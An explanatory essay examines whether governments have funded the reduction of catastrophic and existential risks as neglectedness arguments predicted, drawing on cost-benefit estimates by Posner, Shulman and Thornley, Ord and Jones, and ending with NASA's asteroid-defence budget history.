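# Did governments fund the reduction of catastrophic risks as neglectedness arguments predicted?

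## What was predicted about governments and catastrophic risk

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though writers set different thresholds. Some cost-benefit analysts count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Richard Posner, the American federal judge who wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), more loosely counted anything that threatens the entire world population or very large parts of it, according to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a report of a talk at the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF). Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sorts the possible outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, and a dystopia with no way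 out. The causes usually proposed are asteroid impacts, pandemics (above all engineered ones), nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence.

Much of the protection against these dangers, such as telescopes, vaccine stockpiles and laboratories that test AI models, costs public money. Since the early 2000s, people who study the dangers have made two forecasts about whether governments would provide that money. The first is that states will go on underfunding protection because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. The second is that states will step in once a danger becomes visible, so private effort matters most early on.

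### Why donors needed a forecast

The forecasts had a practical use. Effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, compare causes by asking what one more dollar or one more year of work would achieve. They split the answer into three factors and multiply them:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage by which one extra dollar raises the resources)

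The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. If two problems are equal in scale and tractability, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $10 billion, an extra million dollars raises the first budget by 10 per cent and the second by 0.01 per cent, so it does a thousand times as much good in the first field. But neglectedness matters only when a problem also has scale and tractability, since a field may be empty because nobody knows what to do in it.

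Judging whether a risk is neglected requires deciding which resources to count. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the value of extra work on a risk as p × m, where p is the probability that humanity will face the problem and m is the chance that one more unit of work solves it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) built a model on this in which m shrinks as total resources grow, and the total includes everything that anyone will devote to the problem before the solution is due. Money that a ministry will spend ten years from now therefore lowers the value of a donation today. A cause that receives little funding this year may not be neglected if governments will fund it later, so anyone who ranks causes this way is implicitly predicting public budgets.

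### The argument that states would pay too little

The pessimistic forecast begins with textbook economics. A global public good benefits every country whether or not it paid, and a lower chance of extinction is a nearly pure example, since nobody can deflect a planet-killing asteroid for Americans only. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in an early article on existential risks, quoted in the forum post *X risks are a tragedies of the commons*, that the market may undersupply reductions in existential risk because they are global public goods. Markets also undersupply street lighting, and governments usually solve that problem by taxing everyone who benefits. No world government exists to tax countries in the same way, so each state can enjoy the good while leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding.

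In *Coping with catastrophic risks*, a Project Syndicate column for the first anniversary of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner wrote that free riding can delay precautions in both poor and wealthy countries. Governments of small and poor countries may wait for big, wealthy ones to pay. The wealthy countries' governments know this, and may hold back because paying would reward free riding.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom extended the public-goods argument across generations, arguing that most people who would benefit from lower risk have not been born and can neither pay for it nor vote for it. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, restated the point in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He said that future people cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their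 interests affect present policy only through the values of people now alive.

These two omissions differ in size. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American agency that counts only American lives leaves out roughly 24 of every 25 living beneficiaries. If the future holds trillions of people, as Leigh thinks it could, an agency that counts only the living leaves out hundreds or thousands of people for each one it counts. This larger omission is also the most contestable part of the argument, because many people doubt that a person who never comes to exist has lost anything.

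The last step, which doesn't depend on moral philosophy, is that no voter has seen a global catastrophe. Posner's column gives several reasons why that matters. A disaster that strikes once a century has only about a 4 per cent chance of falling within a four-year term, so a politician who skips the precaution will probably face no consequences. Officials can't respond to every risk, and are likely to ignore those below some threshold altogether. People also handle small probabilities badly and tend to dismiss them. Posner's example was the tsunami itself. If a wave like that comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and sirens, broadcasts and some public education would have cost far less than any reasonable estimate of the losses. Ord adds that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall a case of it, and there are no cases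 of human extinction to recall.

These premises imply that each state pays less than the world would want it to. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that a little more mitigation, M, benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it. He adds a model, absent from Posner's column, in which the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Firms and states have strong reasons to build up A, because capability brings profit or strategic advantage, and weaker reasons to build up D, because defence also benefits their rivals. A government could therefore raise its safety budget every year while the danger grew faster, and spending figures alone would not reveal this.

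Posner proposed a way to estimate how far government spending falls short, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides a government's annual spending against a disaster by the monetary value of the loss if the disaster happened. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. If the best scientific estimate is much higher, the government is spending too little. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Posner's book by the legal scholar Edward Parson, works through the calculation for an asteroid two kilometres across. The impact might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Spending at the time was about $4 million a year, which implies a probability of roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher.

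Parson accepted that conclusion but disliked the method, because it compares total spending with total loss when the question is what the next dollar would buy. If no measure can reduce a risk, the right budget is zero however large the loss, and if a cheap measure removes the risk entirely, the right budget is far below the expected loss. The result also depends on which spending is counted. For abrupt climate change, Posner counted about $2 billion a year of American spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion on technology. Parson included the technology money, placed the catastrophe a few decades in the future, and found an implied probability near 1 in 10,000 a year, within the range suggested by expert surveys. On those figures, climate spending might have been about right or too low by up to a factor of ten, which is far from the result the same test gave for asteroids.

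Stone (2005), another of Posner's reviewers, raised a problem that matters more for prediction in *Anti-Prognostication*. Cost-benefit analysis may show what governments should do without showing what they will do. Stone cited an older study of American water policy by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and J. W. Milliman, who found that the authorities had ignored economists' advice and saw themselves as crusaders for ample and pure water. Stone acknowledged that other scholars thought agencies used cost-benefit analysis routinely. The objection almost helps the forecast of underfunding, because officials who don't use the analysis have no particular reason to spend the amount it recommends. But they could spend too much or too little, and only the arguments about foreigners, the unborn and the unseen explain why they would spend too little.

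Ord's best-remembered line, from *The precipice*, is that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* repeated it in March 2020, and *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, records Ord opening a talk with a version of it. The ice cream figure is a market estimate of about $60 billion for 2018. The world spends far more than that each year on clean energy and public health, some of which lowers existential risk, so the comparison holds only for money aimed specifically at the existential part of each danger. Ord's figures for AI show how small that spending was, with tens of millions of dollars a year going to make AI systems safe and billions to make them more capable. The comparison is a fair measure of attention, but it mixes public and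 private money and doesn't show how much should be spent.

### The expectation that states would step in

Most existential risks are newer than the political institutions that have to deal with them, and Ord thought those institutions might gradually adapt. Other writers gave much more weight to that possibility, mainly in an argument about AI.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. That year he asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well enough without the special efforts that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling for. He gave four reasons for worry: otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety; many who had believed AI was near had not taken safety very seriously; elites had mishandled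 the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War; and AI might arrive suddenly, with little time to prepare.

Then he set out a case for hope, whose basic structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman without claiming that Shulman endorsed the details:

- If visible signals come before AI, elites will probably take safety measures. They took effective measures against asteroids and devote large resources to climate change, and selfishness favours action on AI more than it does on climate, since an AI disaster would hit the decision-makers too.
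- Visible signals probably will come first. Conceptual insights take years of small adjustments, performance in fields such as vision, speech and games improves mostly smoothly, and comparisons with human performance will catch the public eye.
- Once elites take measures, they will manage. They can find the best expert opinion by simple rules of thumb such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help to solve safety problems, and arms races are not insurmountable.

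Muehlhauser, not much reassured, replied that elites often fail to act even after plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would come without visible signals above 10 per cent, and he expected the measures to be insufficient even if elites took them. When he followed up his own question in *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser 2013), he answered "probably not", but said the matter deserved more investigation.

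The follow-up collected opinions from other people. Muehlhauser said the sample was not representative, and most of the names came from a small circle around MIRI, so it can't show how common each view was. The mechanisms people described are more useful. The economist James Miller saw a prisoner's dilemma: if the United States and China both develop AI slowly, each gains by speeding up, and the prize is large enough to make the risk tempting. He thought companies had a perverse incentive too, and compared it to betting on a racehorse with poor odds when the world will end if she loses. A gambler may as well bet everything on her, because the lost money wouldn't matter. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but didn't say why. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor expected humanity to handle AI badly, as it has so much else, and pointed to nuclear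 technology, which was developed in wartime.

The optimists relied on self-interest. Anna Salamon of MIRI replied to Taylor that a German atomic bomb would have benefited somebody, whereas nobody benefits if an AI kills everyone, so there is a lot of incentive to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, observed that AI also threatens people now alive, which gives even those who care nothing for the far future a motive to prevent disaster. The underfunding argument is weakest here, because people alive today may have enough at stake to fund the work even though future generations have no say. Leigh cites a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, in which some calibrations justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk with no weight on future generations. But governments that share an interest in reducing a risk can still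 free ride on each other's spending, so Sinick's point gives them a reason to act without showing that any one of them will pay.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI control, came closest to forecasting what governments would do. In his main scenario, it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that broadly human-level AI is coming, and governments and researchers then become more concerned with safety. Each control problem would be only slightly harder than the one before, and commercial pressure would keep the solutions from falling too far behind. The cryptographer Wei Dai was more pessimistic. In his scenario, AI progresses steadily, control appears to progress with it, and mainstream elites try to slow AI down only at the last minute, when the danger becomes plain, which Dai thought would probably be too late.

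Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper assumed that more people would work on existential risks in the future. It concluded that, other things equal, work should come early and should favour risks that might come early. He also asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute how the total resources for AI safety would compare if human-level AI arrived in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. The five estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. Part of that increase reflects the longer period and a richer world, and the estimates were not specific to governments. Still, they show that well-informed people expected resources for AI safety to grow if there was time.

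### What a budget record could refute

The two forecasts disagree about the direction of spending, but both can be true. Suppose a sound test supports spending $10 billion a year on some risk, and a government raises its spending from $10 million to $100 million after a scare. The optimist would point to the tenfold increase, and the pessimist to the remaining shortfall of 99 per cent. In Dai's scramble, likewise, the state steps in but does too little. Testing the forecasts against budgets therefore requires splitting them into four claims that can fail separately.

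The claim about level is that states spend far less than a cost-benefit test supports. Parson's criticism shows how easily the estimated gap changes, depending on which programmes one counts and what further spending would achieve. A modest gap would prove little either way unless the risk has serious estimates of both costs and benefits. Where those estimates exist, the claim would be refuted if appropriations (the money a legislature actually provides) came within a small multiple of the supported sum, such as half of it. A shortfall by a factor of a hundred would support the claim, even allowing for disputes over the value of a life.

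The prediction that spending follows visible events comes mainly from the optimists, although Posner's threshold of attention also implies it. If officials ignore a risk until something pushes it over a threshold, funding should rise in jumps. A budget that grew through quiet years because of expert argument alone would count against the prediction, as would a conspicuous disaster that didn't increase spending. Muehlhauser's case for hope also requires governments to respond to signals that hurt nobody, such as a steadily rising performance curve. If governments increased funding only after mass deaths, that would confirm the prediction about timing but defeat his case for hope, because an extinction event would leave nobody to respond. Warnings can also lose their effect. Stone quotes Posner's remark that "after enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention", and the book's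 example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned in 1991 that burning oil fields could bring a year without a summer.

The third claim is that however much states spend, they will put national and near-term harms first and underfund international bodies and preparation for the worst cases. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes this claim about biosecurity. It says governments spend billions on health security, but most of the money isn't aimed at the most extreme pandemics, so private donors have to fill the gap.

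Policymakers who correctly pursue their own goal can still spend less on extinction risk than a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the far future) would want. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models policymakers as maximizing U, the expected number of current lives, and a longtermist as maximizing W, the expected number of current and future lives. Both U and W start at 1, and extinction reduces both to 0. Suppose an event would lower U by *u* and W by *w*, and its probability *p* falls as spending on it rises, with diminishing returns. If the risks are small and separate, policymakers with a fixed budget spend until the last dollar on each risk saves the same expected number of current lives, so −*p*′ × *u* equals the same constant, λ, for every risk. To the longtermist, that last dollar is worth −*p*′ × *w*, or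 λ × *w*/*u*. For extinction, *w*/*u* is 1. For a plague that kills a quarter of humanity and from which the population recovers, *u* is 0.25 and *w* is close to 0, so the longtermist would move money from the plague to extinction. If the plague left the population a quarter smaller forever, *w* would also be 0.25, and the longtermist would agree with the policymakers' allocation.

Ordinary outbreaks are far more likely than the worst ones, so a budget tilted towards them does not prove that officials are irrational or ignoring the worst cases. The claim about the composition of spending would be false if states spent as much on the worst version of a hazard as on its everyday versions, or if they funded international bodies on the same scale as their own agencies.

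The fourth claim, about persistence, is that funding fades after a scare. Neither forecast strictly requires this, but Ord's history suggests it. Fear of nuclear war made existential risk a major concern of the twentieth century, among both elites and the public, and discussion of it faded when the Cold War ended. But the danger had diminished too, as *The precipice* grants, and a government that cuts spending because a threat has shrunk is behaving sensibly. The claim therefore has to be that funding falls faster than the risk does. Leigh's lecture gives a better example. Governments had warnings about new pathogens from the outbreaks of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests when COVID arrived. A budget that kept its value after inflation for a decade, without a fresh alarm and through a change of governing party, would refute the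 claim.

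## How much a government should spend, and how to count what it does spend

Anyone who says that states underfund protection needs a figure for what they ought to spend, and few governments will accept one that depends on benefits to foreigners or people not yet born. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley finished in 2025, works out a figure for the United States that counts only American lives. Shulman is the researcher whose reasoning lay behind Muehlhauser's case for hope. The chapter applies a cost-benefit test, which compares a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits, including lives saved. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to do this for major regulations. Congress has no similar duty when it votes money, so a budget can fail the test without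 breaking a rule.

### The calculation for the United States

The test needs a price for lives saved, which economists call the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

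Shulman and Thornley set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 5 billion deaths, and they consider three causes: nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They suppose that a package of measures lowers the chance of such an event over ten years by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if everyone is equally exposed, each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the event. The benefit then follows in four steps:

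- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives saved in expectation
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit because it comes later than the cost. The calculation uses the harshest discount, a rate of 7 per cent for the full ten years, as if the government paid for everything at the start and the risk fell only at the end. It also uses the lowest value of a life in the department's range. The package costs less than $400 billion, so it still passes the cost-benefit test, with about $1.60 of benefit for each dollar spent. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who were alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own.

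The calculation leaves out benefits to foreigners, and it justifies the spending even without counting future generations. If American spending falls far below $400 billion a decade, something other than disregard for these groups must explain the predicted underfunding, perhaps the politics of dangers that nobody has seen. Shulman and Thornley suggest this explanation, and add that an individual who campaigns against a catastrophe bears much of the burden but gets a tiny part of the benefit.

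### What the package costs

Nearly all the money would go to biological measures. The largest item is President Biden's pandemic plan, for which he requested $88.2 billion over five years. Congress did not grant the request. The plan included advanced protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and the estimate assumes a second five years at the same price. The next largest item is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network to monitor rivers and sewage for genetic material whose frequency is changing. The sum for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, is Ord's recommendation for its whole budget and far exceeds what its members pay. The nuclear measures are cheap because many are diplomatic or procedural, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert.

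| Item | Cost over ten years | Average per year | Cut in ten-year risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic plan | $176.4 billion | $17.6 billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| Pathogen monitoring | $122.4 billion ($18.4 billion to build, $10.4 billion a year to run) | $12.2 billion | 1 in 5,300 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | $80 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| Nuclear risk | up to $10 billion | up to $1 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
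| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | up to $1 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| Total | $319.6 billion | $32 billion | 1 in 2,000 |

The authors round the total up to $400 billion. They test the package only as a whole, but the last column applies their cautious values to each item separately.

The yearly averages can serve as benchmarks for real budgets: about $30 billion for American pandemic defence including the monitoring network, $80 million for the convention, and $1 billion for AI. They are rough guesses at what a list of measures would cost, not estimates of optimal spending. The AI figure is the weakest, since Shulman and Thornley say only that safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion" and do not itemize it, but it is precise enough to detect a large gap. If spending half the benchmark would refute the claim of underfunding and spending a hundredth would support it,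 the thresholds for AI are $500 million and $10 million a year. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year.

### Ord's estimates of the risks

The arithmetic above doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Shulman and Thornley need one to make a cut of 0.1 percentage points believable, and they build it from three of Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent risk of catastrophe in a century. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 per cent in a decade, and the package would have to remove roughly an eighteenth of that ten-year risk to achieve the 0.1-point cut.

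The AI and pandemic figures are chances of an existential catastrophe, while the nuclear figure is the chance of a full-scale war. A pandemic could kill 5 billion people and leave survivors who rebuild, so 3 per cent understates the chance of one that deadly. A full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion only if smoke from burning cities caused a severe famine. Shulman expects such a war to kill fewer than 5 billion, though still billions. Ord's estimate for a nuclear war that ends humanity's prospects is one-fiftieth of his estimate for the war itself.

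Ord published the existential risk estimates in 2020, and they cover the century to 2120. Aird (2020) collected them in a database with other people's, including those Pamlin and Armstrong published in 2015 for the chance of extinction or of a collapse without recovery.

| Hazard | Ord, 2020 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0 to 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1 million |
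| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 800,000 |

Ord's total, about 1 in 6, also includes unforeseen dangers. All of these figures are judgements. The two sets nearly agree on asteroids, where there are established models and plenty of evidence, but differ by a factor of about 30,000 on engineered pandemics, where both are scarce. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird replied in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that this sounded remarkably certain for such a subject, and that even the order of magnitude might be in doubt. The figures in the database aren't independent, because many of the people who made them had seen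 one another's numbers.

In early 2024, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had since fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while developments in pandemics and AI had raised the risk in some ways and lowered it in others. The improvement on climate came partly from lower emissions and partly from better knowledge, because scientists now think a given amount of carbon is less likely to cause extreme warming. Funding can bring about either kind of improvement, but only lower emissions make the world safer than it was.

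The package contains nothing against asteroids or supervolcanoes, but the same values give a rough upper limit on spending for each. At $7 million a life, an event that kills five in nine Americans would cost about $1.3 quadrillion. Ord estimates the yearly chance of such an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in 100 million, so removing the danger would be worth about $13 million a year to the United States. For supervolcanoes, the figure is about $1.3 billion a year, because Ord thinks they are a hundred times more likely to end humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a 2020 podcast interview with Ord, lists this comparison among the surprising facts in his book. These limits cover only the worst events, and smaller impacts and eruptions are more likely and could justify more spending.

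### How much depends on one guess

Nobody has measured the cut of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment, which clarifies what the number means but gives no evidence that it is right. They ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match everything we know about ours and differ in what we don't know, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. Their own best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefit about eight times the cost.

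The economic assumptions matter less than the guess about how much the package would cut the risk. If the Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, replaces the $7 million, the benefit rises from $646 billion to about $1.1 trillion. Also using a discount rate of 3 per cent raises it to $1.6 trillion. Together, these changes lower the cut at which a $400 billion package breaks even from 0.06 percentage points to 0.025, a factor of about two and a half. If the true cut were 0.01 points, the package would fail with either set of values. Even at the assumed cut, it would fail by one standard from medicine. American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most that a treatment should cost per year of healthy life gained, and at that price the benefit is only about $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley answer that the threshold dates from the mid-1990s and has no particular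 justification. At $100,000, which they think inflation and growth would more than support, the benefit is $412 billion and the package barely passes.

Ord raised a different problem when he commented on a draft. A package can pass a cost-benefit test on average even if some of its parts waste money, so the test should be applied to each part and each extra dollar. Parson made the same complaint about Posner. The authors agreed that the point was important, and their chapter gives an example that shows why. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance and a monitoring network halves the second. Either measure alone reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in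 place, adding the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point for the same money.

Assessing the items separately strengthens the case for spending on AI more than the case for spending on biology. A $10 billion AI programme breaks even if it removes about one part in 700 of the ten-year AI risk that Ord's estimate implies. The critic James Fodor put the century's existential risk from AI at 0.05 per cent, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure. On Fodor's estimate, the programme would have to remove about a third of the risk to break even, which is a lot to ask but not absurd.

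The biological items cost far more, but they can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck roughly once a century, which implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year. If the biological measures lowered this to 0.8 per cent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. The reduction of a fifth is again an assumption, but people can check it against how real outbreaks spread.

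The result does not carry over to smaller countries. Ord pointed out that Britain has a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so it gets about a twenty-fifth of the benefit from the same programme. A British government that spent $1 billion a year on AI safety would need to cut the ten-year risk by about 1 in 2,600 to break even on British lives alone. Small states are therefore tempted to free ride. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could split the cost, but Ord thought such agreements notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain.

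### Optimal spending on AI

Economists who have looked for the best level of spending, instead of pricing a list, have found much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a selfish person who divides income between consumption and safety. If *s* is the share that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. For an American, $10 million divided by $56,000 a year gives a *V* of about 180. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so safety should take nearly 2 per cent of national income.

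Jones then ran the full model ten million times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The average optimal share was 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. The optimal share was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent, when the risk was small or hard to reduce. Fewer than 2 per cent of runs fell in between. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion, so in this model the country should almost never spend $1 billion a year, but either nothing or hundreds of times as much. Intermediate results are rare partly because Jones assumed that the first dollar buys only slightly more safety than the next. A real field may have a few cheap projects worth funding even if large programmes are not, and the $1 billion benchmark makes most sense as a budget for those projects.

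Growiec and Prettner's estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is higher still. They find that society should give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the odds are as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But this assumes that the spending would remove the risk entirely, and that AI would otherwise raise growth to 30 per cent a year. No government programme offers that certainty, so the figure is an upper limit on what people would pay and doesn't show how large a laboratory's budget should be.

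### Whether concern for the future should count

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend roughly as much on reducing catastrophic risks as a cost-benefit test justifies. Longtermists often argue for spending more because so many people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could keep such a policy. They would add only what citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. If that averaged $5 per American, it would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

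Ord objected that moral concern for future people has a proper place in public policy. He argued that voters elect representatives to further their ideals as well as their interests, and that they admire leaders who see what the public has not yet seen, as in the ending of slavery. Caring equally about future people does not require unlimited sacrifice, just as caring equally about people of every race and birthplace does not. Ord's proposal was moderate. The world spends less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of its income on existential risk, and he would raise that at least a hundredfold, with 1 per cent as a possible longer-term goal. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would win many political arguments, because it bores or repels many people.

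The authors replied that they were proposing a limit on policies, not on arguments. Campaigners may appeal to future generations, and if they persuade people, willingness to pay rises and so does the justified budget. The authors reject government policies that go far beyond what citizens would pay for. Ord thought this left the two sides not too far apart. They still disagree about how far a leader may go beyond what voters want, but that matters only once spending has reached the level that cost-benefit analysis supports.

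### Reading a budget

US federal funding goes through three stages, and only the last provides money. The president makes a budget request, Congress may pass an authorization that permits spending up to some amount, and then an appropriation supplies the funds for a fiscal year, which runs from 1 October of the previous calendar year to 30 September. Headlines about a request or a bill therefore describe proposed spending, much of which can be cut before the appropriation. Biden's Build Back Better bill, for example, at first included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but legislators had cut it by the time the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act.

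A total that covers several years has to be converted to a yearly figure before it can be compared with an annual budget. The $88.2 billion pandemic plan, for example, came to $17.6 billion a year. When Ord commented on the draft, he mistakenly compared the $400 billion package with a single year of American output, and the authors pointed out that it covered a decade.

Governments can also announce old money under a new label. If a ministry moves $50 million from a field's existing research grants into a new institute, the field gains nothing unless the institute spends the money better. The relevant figure is the change in the combined budget for the grants and the institute.

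The hardest decision is which programmes to include. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley consider much of it ill-suited to the most extreme threats. A general public-health budget is broader still, since it includes many programmes that exist for other reasons but would help a little in a catastrophe. Counting all of it overstates a government's spending on catastrophic risks, but counting only programmes with "catastrophic" in the title leaves out real protection, as Posner did when he omitted $3 billion of climate technology. Where the records allow, it is better to give both the broad total and the amount aimed at the worst cases.

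## Asteroid detection and deflection

The two forecasts are easiest to test on asteroids. Astronomers can count the objects, estimate how many they have missed and project most orbits about a century ahead. NASA also has a separate budget for asteroid defence. The cause had almost no constituency in the 1990s, when no industry depended on it and no voter had lost a relative to an impact.

### A comet and two mandates

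In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study how astronomers might find threatening asteroids. The resulting 1992 report proposed six dedicated telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund them. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth in its atmosphere. The magazine Astronomy (2025) describes the collision as a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. In 1998 Congress told NASA to search for asteroids more than one kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers had found about 200 of them, some 20 per cent of the total, and the goal was to find 90 per cent within ten years.

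NASA spent about $4 million a year on the search, less than half the running cost in the 1992 plan. This was nearly enough to meet the deadline. Astronomers passed 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre around 2010, about two years late. A 2025 NASA tally lists 874 of them, with an estimated 50 still to find, which puts the share found at about 95 per cent.

A 2005 law set a much harder goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but not the world. Congress attached no money to the goal, and for five years the search continued on less than $4 million a year. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that this was less than employees at NASA headquarters spent on travel. Casey Dreier is head of space policy at the Planetary Society, an American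 membership organisation that lobbies for space exploration.

Less than half of these asteroids had been found by the deadline, and that is still true. NASA's 2025 tally lists 11,373 found and about 14,000 still missing, which puts the share found at 45 per cent. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put it at about 40 per cent of some 25,000, according to The Washington Times (2026). Dreier also gave 40 per cent for January 2019, although surveys found many more asteroids between the two dates. These shares are rough because the total includes an estimate of how many asteroids remain undiscovered.

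### What moved the budget

The table shows NASA's planetary defence budget in selected years. Most figures up to FY2019 are Dreier's, and those from FY2024 onwards are based on NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The conversion to 2024 prices uses US consumer prices and assumes 3 per cent annual inflation after 2024.

| Fiscal year | $ million | In 2024 prices | Main reason for the change |
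|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 5 | Ground telescopes only |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 28 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 54 | Plan to move an asteroid to the Moon |
| 2016 | 50 | 65 | First money for the DART deflection test |
| 2018 | 76 | 95 | Congress adds money for DART |
| 2019 | 157 | 193 | Main construction of DART |
| 2023 | 137.8 | 142 | DART over, new telescope delayed |
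| 2024 | 296.7 | 297 | Construction of the NEO Surveyor telescope |
| 2026 | about 338 | about 319 | Congress gives the telescope $300 million |
| 2027 (plan of 2025) | 346.3 | about 317 | Peak of telescope construction |
| 2028 (plan of 2025) | 81.0 | about 72 | Telescope finished |

The FY2026 figure combines the $300 million Congress provided for the telescope with the $38 million NASA requested for everything else. Adjusted for inflation, the budget grew about 55-fold between FY2009 and FY2024.

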